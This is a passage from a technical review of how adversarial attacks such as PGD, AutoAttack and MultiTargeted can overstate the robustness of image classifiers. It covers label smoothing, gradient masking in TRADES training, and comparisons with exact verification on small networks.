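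They also drew a million random linear classifiers with three classes and attacked each with two restarts. PGD on the ordinary loss succeeded in 96.16% of the cases where an adversarial example existed, but in only 92.39% when just one wrong class was reachable. Fewer wrong classes are probably reachable in more robust networks, so this weakness matters most for the networks that seem most robust.

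The proof doesn't cover networks with curved logits, and Gowal and colleagues construct examples where the ordinary loss works better. On the CIFAR-10 challenge network of Mądry and colleagues, MultiTargeted was only slightly stronger than PGD. PGD with 1,000 steps and 180 restarts reduced accuracy to 44.51%, and MultiTargeted with the same amount of computation reduced it to 44.05%. MultiTargeted made more difference on the ImageNet networks from *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*. Under random-target attacks, the network with denoising was a few points more accurate than the one without it, but under MultiTargeted the two were about equal.

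Switching from five untargeted runs of Auto-PGD with the DLR loss to nine targeted runs lowered the feature scattering network's accuracy from 48.96% to 37.29%. The same switch lowered the challenge network's accuracy by only 1.75 points.

Label smoothing is a plausible reason. It trains the network to give all the wrong classes equal probability, so their logits end up close together. The second-place class may then lead the other wrong classes by only a tiny amount, so the attacker learns little from their ranking about which class is easiest to reach.

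Label smoothing also rules out the vanishing gradient seen in the previous cases. If the label assigns 0.5 to the correct class and divides the rest equally among nine others, the ideal gap between the correct class's logit and each of the others is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, which is far too small for the cross-entropy gradient to round to zero.

### When one logit drowns out the other

Choosing a good target doesn't guarantee a good direction. The CW loss has two terms, the wrong logit to be raised and the correct logit to be lowered, and its gradient is their sum:

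$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CW} = \nabla_x z_{\max} - \nabla_x z_y$$

where $z_{\max}$ is the highest wrong-class logit. Ma and colleagues found networks on which the second term is much larger than the first and points in an unhelpful direction. They call this imbalanced gradients. Because PGD uses only the sign of the sum, the smaller term has no influence on any pixel value where the two disagree.

Suppose an attacker can move an image up to 2 units along a line, and the logits are as follows:

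| Position | Correct logit | Wrong logit | CW loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| 0 (the original image) | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| +2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

Near the original image, moving one unit right lowers the correct logit by 1.5 and the wrong logit by 0.5, so the CW loss rises by 1 and PGD moves right. It stops at +2, where the label is still correct. An attack that only tried to raise the wrong logit would move left and reach the error at −2, even though the correct logit rises on the way.

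To measure the imbalance, Ma and colleagues take only the pixel values where the two terms disagree. They add up the absolute gradient of the CW loss over those where the wrong logit dominates ($r_1$) and those where the correct logit dominates ($r_2$), then compute

$$\mathrm{GIR} = \max\left(\frac{r_1}{r_2}, \frac{r_2}{r_1}\right)$$

The ratio was much higher for feature scattering than for ordinary adversarial training. But it doesn't predict how far PGD will overstate robustness, because it describes the gradient only at the starting image and can change during the attack.

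A more direct test was to run PGD-20 on the two terms of the CW loss separately. Attacking only the wrong logit was weaker than attacking the full loss on an ordinary PGD-trained network, as expected when half of the objective is discarded. But it was stronger on feature scattering and three other networks. This is the best evidence for the explanation because the step size and number of steps stayed the same.

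Ma and colleagues also trained networks with and without label smoothing to see whether it causes the imbalance. With ordinary adversarial training, smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%, but accuracy under their own, stronger attack barely changed, from 44.70% to 44.54%. A network trained with smoothing but without adversarial training had 10.86% accuracy under PGD and 0% under the stronger attack.

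That attack, called Margin Decomposition, optimizes one of the two logits for its first 20 steps and the full CW loss for the next 80. It alternates between the logits with each restart. It lowered feature scattering's accuracy to 42.16% without choosing a target class.

Ma and colleagues compare this with 69.56% for PGD on the CW loss, but their baseline was evidently weak, since Croce and Hein lowered accuracy to 55.98% with the same loss. Their best untargeted PGD run left 46.57%, so the real improvement is closer to four points. Margin Decomposition also begins with steps of $2\epsilon$, and Ma and colleagues found that large first steps made it clearly stronger, so splitting the loss can't account for all of the improvement.

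### What very large steps suggest

Steps of $2\epsilon$ are usually a poor choice. Each one moves a pixel value to an edge of its range, so the search jumps between corners and can't stop at values in between. Replacing steps of $\epsilon/10$ with steps of $2\epsilon$ weakened PGD on cross-entropy by 1.5 points on the challenge network but strengthened it by 10 points on feature scattering.

A hundred steps of 0.8 can cover 80 units, five times the width of the allowed range, so the small steps could have reached the adversarial examples. They seem to have failed because the loss around the original image slopes away from many of those examples, and a search that follows the slope closely misses them.

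Croce and Hein suspect that such large steps work rather like a random search. Even so, the gradient must have carried some information, because the purely random search by Ma and colleagues found nothing. The gradient was probably more useful at the distant corners than near the image. Momentum made the large steps less effective, leaving 61.15% accuracy instead of 57.31% with the cross-entropy loss, possibly because it preserved a misleading early direction.

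Large steps and targeting also seem to fix different parts of the problem. The table combines results from Croce and Hein with MultiTargeted runs by Ma and colleagues on feature scattering and two related networks:

| Attack | Feature scattering | Adversarial interpolation | Sensible adversarial learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW loss, steps of $\epsilon/10$ | 55.98% | 67.00% | 56.85% |
| CW loss, steps of $2\epsilon$ | 48.59% | 57.87% | 50.26% |
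| MultiTargeted, steps of $\epsilon/10$ | 43.37% | 66.30% | 48.40% |
| Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss | 37.29% | 37.54% | 35.93% |

MultiTargeted with small steps was nearly useless against adversarial interpolation. Auto-PGD also tried every wrong class but left accuracy 29 points lower. Its initial step size of $2\epsilon$ explains some of the difference, and its loss function probably explains more.

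Write $m$ for the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits. While the network's label is still correct, the gradient of the targeted DLR loss is proportional to

$$(z_y-m)\,\nabla_x z_t \;-\; (z_t-m)\,\nabla_x z_y \;-\; (z_y-z_t)\,\nabla_x m$$

If the correct logit is 3, the target's is 1 and $m$ is 0.8, the weights are 2.2 on the target's logit, −0.2 on the correct logit and −2.0 on $m$. The correct logit's weight is one eleventh the size of the target's, whereas the CW loss gives the two logits weights of equal size. The DLR loss therefore greatly reduces the term that Ma and colleagues identify as misleading when the wrong logits are close together, as label smoothing encourages.

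Croce and Hein's untargeted results are mostly consistent with this. With steps of $2\epsilon$, replacing the CW loss with DLR lowered the accuracy of adversarial interpolation from 57.87% to 46.72% but slightly raised that of the challenge network. It changed the accuracy of feature scattering by only two percentage points, so targeting accounts for more of the drop there.

Changing the loss during a run can also strengthen an attack. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that no single loss was reliable on every network it tested. Combining cross-entropy with the CW or DLR loss in one run lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.05 or 1.39 points on average.

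### Interpolation, sensible examples and bilateral training

The same pattern appears in four other CIFAR-10 networks from three training methods. Adversarial interpolation, by Haichao Zhang and Wei Xu, trains on images perturbed with an interpolation scheme and alters their labels. Sensible adversarial learning, by Jungeum Kim and Xiao Wang, stops perturbing a training image once its loss passes a threshold, for example when the correct class's probability falls to 0.7.

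Bilateral training, from Wang and Zhang, perturbs both the image and the label. One of its two released networks in the table below, R-MC-LA-4, trained on images perturbed by one step towards the wrong class with the highest probability. The new label gives wrong class $k$ the weight

$$y'_k = \frac{\epsilon_y}{n-1}\cdot\frac{v_k - v_{\min}+\gamma}{\bar v - v_{\min}+\gamma}, \qquad v_k = -\log p_k$$

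where $n$ is the number of classes, $\epsilon_y$ is the weight taken from the correct class, $v_{\min}$ and $\bar v$ are the smallest and average $v_k$ among the wrong classes, and $\gamma$ is a small constant. The most likely wrong class gets almost nothing and the least likely gets the most. If all the wrong classes are equally likely, the formula reduces to ordinary label smoothing.

| Network | Reported | PGD on cross-entropy, steps of $\epsilon/10$ | The same, steps of $2\epsilon$ | Auto-PGD on DLR, untargeted | Auto-PGD on DLR, targeted | AutoAttack |
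|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 67.38% | 57.31% | 48.96% | 37.29% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.69% | 62.52% | 49.40% | 37.54% | 36.45% |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 57.23% | 59.16% | 51.29% | 48.41% | 35.93% | 34.22% |
| Bilateral, R-MOSA-LA-4 | 58.6% | 61.92% | 54.96% | 40.33% | 33.61% | 29.35% |
| Bilateral, R-MC-LA-4 | 66.9% | 69.63% | 61.03% | 36.58% | 29.73% | 26.93% |
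| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.93% | 46.46% | 46.03% | 44.28% | 44.04% |

Very large steps strengthened PGD by 7 to 10 points on each of the first five networks, and targeting strengthened Auto-PGD by another 7 to 12. Square Attack beat small-step PGD with cross-entropy loss on three of the five, but not on sensible adversarial learning or R-MOSA-LA-4, so it would not have reliably shown that small-step PGD was too weak.

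The 66.9% reported for R-MC-LA-4 comes from only 20 steps on cross-entropy. Wang and Zhang also attacked their best network of this type with 1,000 steps, which left 61.4% accuracy on cross-entropy and 59.3% on the CW loss. The 1,000-step CW attack therefore removed 7.6 of the 40 points that AutoAttack removed. They found that adversarial images made on other networks were weaker than direct attacks, and concluded that their models didn't suffer from gradient masking.

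The reasoning behind bilateral training may have encouraged the problem. Wang and Zhang had noticed that adversarially trained networks have much smaller loss gradients than ordinary ones, with an average squared size of 3.8 instead of 395. They tried to make the gradients small because they expected this to defeat gradient-based attacks with any number of steps. But a small gradient at an image only limits how fast the loss changes close to that image, and the loss could still be high 8 units away. Gradient-based attacks can also fail on a network that still has adversarial examples.

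They probably also chose the wrong training budget because they relied on PGD. In their tests at a budget of 8, the networks trained at 4 scored 60.3% under CW-200, while those trained at 8 scored 53.6%. The order appears to reverse under AutoAttack. R-MOSA-LA-4 scored 29.35%, while Ma and colleagues measured 36.61% for R-MOSA-LA-8, which, judging by its name, was trained at the larger budget.

These networks still classified 27% to 37% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, so none collapsed as FGSM-trained networks do. An ordinarily trained network scored 0% under PGD. When Ma and colleagues replaced two of AutoAttack's four attacks with their own, accuracy fell by only another 0.40 percentage points for feature scattering and 0.35 for sensible adversarial learning. All five networks were 7 to 17 points less accurate than the challenge network under attack, but 3 to 6 points more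 accurate on unaltered images.

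## TRADES and masking that depends on training settings

TRADES is a mainstream training method, and unlike feature scattering, it held up fairly well under AutoAttack. Its released CIFAR-10 network lost only 3.35 points. But researchers found in 2024 that TRADES sometimes produces a network with masked gradients, depending on the training settings and even the random seed.

### A penalty on changed predictions

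*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits a network's robust error into the share of images it misclassifies without any attack and the share it classifies correctly but that lie within the perturbation budget of the decision boundary.

Reducing one part of the robust error can increase the other. In the TRADES paper's example, the inputs are points on a line, cut into strips of width $\epsilon$ with alternating labels. A classifier that follows the strips makes no errors on unaltered points, but an attacker can push every point into a neighbouring strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of 50%, with or without an attack.

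TRADES gives each part its own term in the training loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathrm{CE}(f(x),y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

$f(x)$ is the network's list of class probabilities, and CE is the cross-entropy on the unaltered image. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only when they match. The constant $\beta$, which Zhang and colleagues write as $1/\lambda$, weights the penalty.

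Suppose the network gives a picture of a cat probabilities of 0.7 for "cat", 0.2 for "dog" and 0.1 for "truck", and a perturbation changes them to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The network still predicts "cat", but the divergence between the two sets of probabilities is about 0.097. With $\beta = 6$ this adds 0.58 to the loss, more than the 0.36 from the cross-entropy term.

A higher $\beta$ makes the network more robust but less accurate on unaltered images. On an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network, increasing $\beta$ from 1 to 5 raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 44.7% to 50.6% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 87.0% to 81.7%.

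The training attack is still PGD, but it increases the divergence instead of the loss for the correct label, so it doesn't need the label. If the network misclassifies the unaltered image, the attack pushes the prediction away from the wrong answer, and the penalty trains the network to keep giving that answer.

PGD also can't start from the unaltered image, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero there and so the gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore first add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, about a quarter of one level on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Ordinary PGD training usually starts from a random point anywhere in the budget. On CIFAR-10, TRADES then takes 10 steps of 0.007 within a budget of 0.031.

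Adversarial logit pairing also penalised differences between outputs on clean and perturbed images, but its attack optimised a different objective. In TRADES, the attack maximises the same divergence that the penalty measures, which may partly explain why TRADES held up better. Still, a network could in principle keep this penalty low too by making the training attack fail.

### The released CIFAR-10 network

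The released network is a 34-layer wide residual network trained with $\beta = 6$. It classifies 84.92% of unaltered test images correctly. Zhang and colleagues ran the first two attacks below, and Croce and Hein ran the others:

| Attack at a budget of 0.031 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD-20 | 56.61% |
| PGD-1,000 | 56.43% |
| PGD-100 on cross-entropy, 5 restarts | 55.24% |
| PGD-100 on the CW loss, 5 restarts | 54.06% |
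| Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss | 53.10% |
| AutoAttack | 53.08% |

Going from 20 PGD steps to 1,000 broke only 18 more of the 10,000 test images, but AutoAttack broke another 335. Five runs of 100 steps lowered accuracy by 1.19 points more than 1,000 steps had, with half as many gradient computations. Restarts probably made the difference. Step size probably didn't, because Croce and Hein got almost the same result (55.28%) with steps close to the 0.003 used in the original PGD-20 test. Switching to the CW loss lowered accuracy by another 1.18 points, and AutoAttack lowered it by a further 0.98.

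Restarts, a better loss and a more varied search each account for about a third of the overestimate. The total overestimate is slightly below the median drop of 3.9 points in Croce and Hein's test of 49 networks.

Nothing in these results suggests gradient masking. The gradient-free Square Attack left accuracy at 59.43%, well above the accuracy under gradient attacks. Very large PGD steps, which had made the attack on feature scattering much stronger, made it about one percentage point weaker here.

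Zhang and colleagues also report 81.24% accuracy under an attack labelled "C&W", 27 points higher than under PGD on the CW loss. They cite the original Carlini-Wagner attack and may have run its usual $\ell_2$ version, which isn't a fair test of an $\ell_\infty$ budget. A reader who took the C&W attack for the stronger of their two tests would have overestimated the network's robustness by 28 points.

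The MNIST network from the same paper had an accuracy of 95.60% under PGD-1,000 and 92.81% under AutoAttack, a drop of ordinary size. But Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered accuracy to 92.97% on its own, while the best gradient attack in AutoAttack lowered it only to 93.58%. The network's gradients seem slightly misleading, as they were on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues.

### Runs that mask their gradients

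Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found a much larger failure. They trained 18-layer residual networks with TRADES, with ten random seeds per combination of settings, and compared accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack. Some runs were far more accurate under PGD than under AutoAttack, while others with the same settings showed a normal gap.

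One of the unstable runs, on CIFAR-100, gave these results:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 28.7% |
| Square Attack | 12.2% |
| AutoAttack | 10.4% |

PGD-10 overestimated this network's robustness almost threefold. An attack that uses only the network's outputs was 16.5 points stronger than one that uses its gradients, which is hard to explain without gradient masking. On the released CIFAR-10 network, however, Square Attack, which uses only outputs, was about four points weaker than PGD.

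The failure was more likely with smaller batches, a lower $\beta$ and a larger learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. It was also more likely on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, so Li and colleagues link it to the number of classes as well.

Small batches and large learning rates both make the updates noisier. A noisy update may occasionally move the weights into a region where the short training attack stops working, much as in the collapse of FGSM training. A low $\beta$ would do little to discourage this, because the penalty contributes less to the loss. This mechanism would fit the pattern, but it is a guess.

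People choose a low $\beta$ when they want to keep accuracy on unaltered images high, but masking is more common at low values. The TRADES network that Zhang and colleagues trained with $\beta = 1$ classified 88.64% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, almost four points more than the one with $\beta = 6$.

Ten seeds are enough to show that masking occurs but too few to rule it out for a given setting. If none of ten runs shows masking, the true rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

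Choosing among runs can make it more likely that the selected network is masked. Researchers commonly keep the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy, and a masked network scores well on that measure. If one run in ten is masked and a researcher trains five, there is a 41% chance that at least one is masked, and the researcher may well keep that one because it has the best PGD accuracy.

### The first-order stationarity measure

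To find out what was happening in the unstable runs, Li and colleagues used a score called the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. Yisen Wang and colleagues had introduced it in 2019 to measure how well a training attack has converged. If $x'$ is the point where the attack stopped and $g$ is the gradient of the attack's loss there, the score is

$$c(x') = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \langle z-x',\, g\rangle = \epsilon\|g\|_1 - \langle x'-x,\, g\rangle$$

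The angle brackets denote the dot product, and $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $g$. The score estimates how much further the loss could rise within the budget if its slope stayed the same as at $x'$.

In a one-pixel example with a budget of 8, the loss at the end point rises by 0.5 for each unit the pixel moves up. If the attack stopped at +8, the score is $8\times0.5 - 8\times0.5 = 0$, because the pixel has no room left to move up. The score is 4 if the attack stopped at 0, and 8 if it stopped at −8.

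On a smooth loss surface, ten PGD steps push most pixel values to the edge that the gradient favours, and the score stays low. On a rough surface, the gradient at the end point may be large and point in a quite different direction from the one the attack took, which makes the score high. Li and colleagues used the score, along with the behaviour of the inner maximisation and the gradients themselves, to identify gradient masking as the cause of the inflated accuracies.

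A high score is therefore a useful warning, but a low score doesn't rule out masking. When cross-entropy gradients round to zero, as on the network of Atzmon and colleagues, $g$ is zero and so is the score, although the attack has hardly changed the input. The score is also zero at a low local peak of the loss, even if there are much higher peaks elsewhere in the budget. Rescaling the logits can also change the score, because it depends on the size of the gradient, so a threshold chosen for one network may not suit another.

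*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) has since included the measure in a testing framework, which computes it before running attacks that need much more compute. The paper also reviews nine sources on robustness testing. It lists the belief that TRADES is safe among five claims that the literature contradicts, and gives masking under certain settings as the reason. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations flagged by the framework's pre-screening did have masking, but this figure doesn't measure how many masked networks the pre-screening missed.

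### Recovery and added noise

Some of the unstable runs recovered on their own later in training, and their accuracy under PGD was no longer inflated. Li and colleagues call this self-healing. PGD can therefore badly overstate a network's robustness at one epoch and measure it fairly at another epoch of the same run. Masking in TRADES isn't always permanent, whereas the collapse in FGSM training tends to persist.

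Based on these recoveries, Li and colleagues recommend monitoring the stationarity score during training and adding Gaussian noise to the input images whenever the score exceeds a threshold. The idea has some independent support, since noise on the training images also prevents the collapse in FGSM training. Adversarial weight perturbation, which attacks the weights as well as the images during training, did not solve the problem.

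The other options they give are simpler. One is to change the settings to make masking less likely, and the other is to retrain when it occurs. But retraining requires someone to notice the masking, and PGD accuracy alone will make the model look robust. The noise remedy has a related limit. It acts only when the score rises, so masking that leaves the score low would not trigger it.

### Robustness belongs to a trained network

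AutoAttack's 53.08% applies to only one set of weights. Another TRADES network may be less robust, or PGD may measure its robustness less accurately. Supporting a claim about TRADES in general requires training several networks and attacking each one properly. This is true even without masking, because ordinary training choices can change measured robustness by more than many proposed improvements do.

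The best evidence comes from Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, a later paper from the lead author of the work on fixed class centres. They compared the settings in 21 adversarial-training papers and found batch sizes from 32 to 256 and three different values of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each update. They then varied these settings one at a time. With ordinary PGD training on a 34-layer wide network, weight decay had this effect at 8/255:

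| Weight decay | Unaltered images | PGD-10, 5 restarts | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

Accuracy on unaltered images barely changed, so an ordinary test would not reveal the difference. Robust accuracy rose by 7.15 points under PGD-10 and 5.76 points under AutoAttack. The gain is mostly real, but PGD-10 overstates it by about a quarter.

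The optimiser and batch size also affected robustness. On an 18-layer network, switching from the usual optimiser, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, to Adam lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.51% to 44.04%. On the wide network, increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 without adjusting the learning rate lowered accuracy under PGD-10 by 6.4 points, and scaling the learning rate to match recovered 5.3 of them.

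Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with the original weight decay of 0.0002 and got 51.85% accuracy under AutoAttack, over a point below the released network. Raising the weight decay to 0.0005 gave 54.64%, over a point above the released network. Five runs with the higher value averaged 54.28% with a standard deviation of 0.24 points, so the random seed made little difference at these settings, unlike at the unstable ones that Li and colleagues describe.

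This also changes how TRADES compares with PGD training. Under AutoAttack, the released TRADES network leads the challenge network of Mądry and colleagues by nine points. When Pang and colleagues trained both methods on the same architecture with the same weight decay, TRADES led by 53.83% to 52.19%. Most of the original lead therefore seems to have come from how the two networks were trained rather than from the new loss. The TRADES code, for instance, stopped training one epoch after lowering the learning rate, which avoids the drop in robustness that often comes later.

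A training choice can also change how much PGD overstates robustness. Some methods stop the training attack shortly after it makes the network misclassify an image. On the wide network, one version of this raised accuracy on unaltered images from 86.07% to 88.81%. It lowered accuracy by only 0.19 points under PGD-10, but by 2.38 points under AutoAttack.

More PGD steps would probably not have settled such comparisons. Pang and colleagues attacked their PGD-trained 18-layer network first with 10 steps and five restarts, then with 1,000 steps and ten restarts. The longer attack took 200 times the computation and lowered accuracy from 53.58% to 52.31%. Accuracy was 50.55% under the same long attack with the CW loss and 48.51% under AutoAttack.

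## Small networks whose true robustness can be computed

An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a verifier gives a lower bound. For each image, the verifier tries to prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the predicted label. On some small networks, it can determine whether such a perturbation exists for every test image, which gives the true robust accuracy. Researchers have used these networks to measure how many errors an attack misses.

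### How a verifier proves that an image is safe

The verifier has to show that the correct logit stays above every other logit, whatever the attacker does:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big(z_y(x+\delta)-z_i(x+\delta)\big) > 0\quad\text{for every } i\neq y$$

A verifier computes a lower bound on this margin, whereas PGD searches for low values of it. If the bound is positive for every wrong class, the image is provably robust.

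Interval bound propagation is the method that needs the least computation, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026). It starts with the range of values each pixel can take and computes the range of each unit, layer by layer. If a layer's inputs have midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $r$, its outputs have midpoints $W\mu+b$ and half-widths $|W|r$, where $W$ and $b$ are the layer's weights and biases. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of a range with zero.

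These ranges are often far too wide, because the method treats the units as independent. Suppose the attacker can change a pixel by $\delta$, between −1 and 1. Two units compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(\delta)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-\delta)$, and the margin is 1.5 minus their sum. Each unit ranges from 0 to 1, so interval arithmetic allows both to equal 1 and gives the margin a lower bound of −0.5, which is too low to prove robustness. But at least one unit is zero for any $\delta$, so the margin never falls below 0.5.

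An exact verifier finds the minimum margin by splitting the problem into cases. The margin is $1.5-\delta$ when $\delta$ is positive and $1.5+\delta$ when it is negative. The network is linear within each case, so each minimum is easy to compute.

Linear relaxation is a compromise between the two. It bounds each ReLU above and below with straight lines. Here the upper lines are $(1+\delta)/2$ and $(1-\delta)/2$, which sum to 1, so this method also gives 0.5. In deeper networks the gaps between the lines and the ReLUs accumulate, and the bound becomes loose.

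Interval and linear methods are incomplete verifiers. When they fail to prove that an image is robust, the image may have an adversarial example, or the bound may be too loose. A complete verifier gives a definite answer for every image if it has enough time.

### Why exact verification is limited to small or specially trained networks

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, built a complete verifier by turning each ReLU into a switch. If a ReLU has input $v$ between $l<0$ and $u>0$, its output $h$ has to satisfy

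$$h\ge 0,\quad h\ge v,\quad h\le u\,a,\quad h\le v-l(1-a),\quad a\in\{0,1\}$$

Setting $a=0$ forces the output to zero, and setting $a=1$ forces it to equal the input. A standard solver then searches for an allowed image on which a wrong class gets the highest score. It either finds one, which is an adversarial example, or proves that none exists.

In the worst case, each switch doubles the number of cases to check. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all networks. But a ReLU needs a switch only if its input can change sign within the budget, and the number of ReLUs that need one depends strongly on how the network was trained. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same 4,804 ReLUs at a budget of 0.1. One was trained with Eric Wong and Zico Kolter's method, which minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss.

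| Training | ReLUs that might switch | Wrong labels ruled out early | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provable bound | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 seconds |
| PGD | 546 | 3.1 | 136 seconds |

With 546 switches, there are about $10^{164}$ combinations. The solver can rule out most of them in large groups, but it still took almost forty times as long on the PGD-trained network.

The total number of units is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the study had 107,496 ReLUs, of which about 1,900 could switch between active and inactive under perturbations of up to 8/255 to a typical CIFAR-10 image. The solver left only 0.31% of the test images undecided. However, this network had also been trained for verification, and it classified only 27% of unaltered images correctly. For a much smaller MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 units, the solver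 left 16.45% of the images undecided after 20 minutes each.

### Exact smallest perturbations and the Carlini-Wagner attack

*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) compared the Carlini-Wagner attack's results with the exact smallest distortions that produce adversarial examples. The researchers used an MNIST network with three layers of 24 units and about 20,000 weights, which classified 97% of unaltered digits correctly. They trained a second version using the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

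They chose ten test images and targeted all nine wrong labels for each, which gave 90 cases per network. The Carlini-Wagner attack, adapted to the $\ell_\infty$ norm, found a first adversarial example. Reluplex, a complete verifier, then checked whether a closer one existed, and a binary search determined the smallest distance to within 0.001.

| Network | Cases finished | Average distance, Carlini-Wagner | Average distance, exact | Average gap per case |
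|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial training | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |

The attack came equally close to the true minimum on both networks. If adversarial training had mainly made the gradients less useful, the gap between the attack's result and the true minimum should have been larger on the adversarially trained network. In the 35 cases where the exact computation finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the average distance to the nearest adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. In seven of those cases, however, it made the nearest adversarial example closer, by an average of 12.8%.

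Some individual gaps were much larger than the average. For a picture of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the exact distances were 21% to 47% shorter than those the attack found. In the worst cases, gradient descent first moved away from the nearest adversarial example and then settled on a more distant one. A small first step in the right direction fixed this, but random first steps didn't help much, so restarts might not have closed these gaps.

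Ten images are a small sample, and the cases Reluplex finished weren't typical. On the ordinary network, the Carlini-Wagner distance averaged 0.042 in those cases but 0.063 over all 90. Reluplex seems to have finished more often when an adversarial example was close, so the attack's error in the cases it didn't finish is unknown.

Combining attacks seems to reduce the error. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) also tested networks small enough for exact verification. A pool of strong attacks found distances that averaged 4.09% above the exact ones on MNIST and 2.21% above them on CIFAR-10. The two sets of distances were strongly correlated, so a simple linear formula could correct much of the overestimate.

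An error in distance changes the measured robust accuracy only if the budget lies between the true distance and the one the attack finds. For the adversarially trained network, the true distance averages 0.193 and the attack's averages 0.211. An image with those distances would wrongly count as robust at a budget of 0.2, but the attack would give the correct result at 0.1 or 0.3.

### How many errors PGD missed on MNIST

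Tjeng and colleagues measured this effect on all 10,000 MNIST test images. For the networks below, their verifier determined whether each image had an adversarial example within the perturbation budget, so the exact column gives the true robust accuracy. The convolutional networks share one small architecture, and each was trained for the budget shown.

| Network | Budget | Unaltered images | PGD | Exact | Share of attackable images PGD found |
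|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained, two layers of 200 units | 0.1 | 95.98% | 90.97% | 90.26% | 88% |
| Convolutional, trained for verification | 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 89% |
| Convolutional, trained for verification | 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82% |
| Convolutional, trained for verification | 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 79% |
| Convolutional, trained for verification | 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 57% |

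PGD overestimated the PGD-trained network's robust accuracy by 0.71 percentage points, or 71 images. On the convolutional networks, the overestimate grew from 0.27 points at a perturbation limit of 0.1 to 9.76 points at 0.4.

Tjeng and colleagues grouped images by the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example to see which ones PGD missed. A PGD run with one random start almost always succeeded when that distance was small, but its success rate dropped sharply as the distance approached the budget. This makes sense because if the nearest adversarial example is close, a large part of the allowed set probably leads to an error, and a random start is likely to land somewhere useful. If it is near the edge of the budget, there may be only a small region to find.

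They point out that this could produce networks that look robust under PGD but aren't. This would happen if training only pushed adversarial examples out to just inside the budget, where PGD tends to miss them. Adversarial training does push them outwards, so the concern is real, although the 0.71-point gap suggests the problem had little effect on this network.

That is the study's only exact result for a PGD-trained network, and the network is very small. Its training also included a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. This probably made it easier to verify, because setting small weights to zero made another network much easier to verify. For the PGD-trained convolutional network from the timing comparison, accuracy under PGD was 95.90%, while the verifier could only narrow the true figure to between 92.79% and 95.79%. PGD therefore overestimated that network's robustness by between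 0.11 and 3.11 points.

### A network trained to make the bounds tight

The MNIST network in the AutoAttack sweep that has a proven lower bound comes from work by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. At a budget of 0.3, the figures for this network are:

| Measurement | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 98.38% |
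| Originally reported under attack | 96.38% |
| Best single gradient attack in AutoAttack | 94.88% |
| AutoAttack | 93.96% |
| Proven lower bound | 93.32% |

These bounds leave at most 64 of the 10,000 images in doubt, so an attacker can break between 4.42% and 5.06% of the test images that the network normally gets right. The original attack broke 2.00%, less than half of the breakable images, and AutoAttack broke at least 87% of the breakable images. Nearly all of AutoAttack's success came from the gradient-free Square Attack, which reached 93.97% alone. The attackers of the MNIST challenge network had no such bound, so they could not know how many errors remained.

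The interval is narrow partly because of how the network was trained. Zhang and colleagues lowered a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas PGD training lowers the loss on images that an attack finds. They combined interval bounds with CROWN, a linear relaxation method, and relied on CROWN early in training, when interval bounds are very loose. The network gradually learned weights for which the interval bounds were tight. PGD training does not optimize the weights for this.

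How tight these bounds are can depend heavily on the verifier. Zhang and colleagues trained a small MNIST network using only interval bounds, then verified it in three ways at a budget of 0.3. With interval bounds, they proved 89.32% robust accuracy. With CROWN, which is usually tighter, they proved only 34.74%, and with an older linear method, 2.23%. A low proven figure may therefore be due more to the verifier than to the network.

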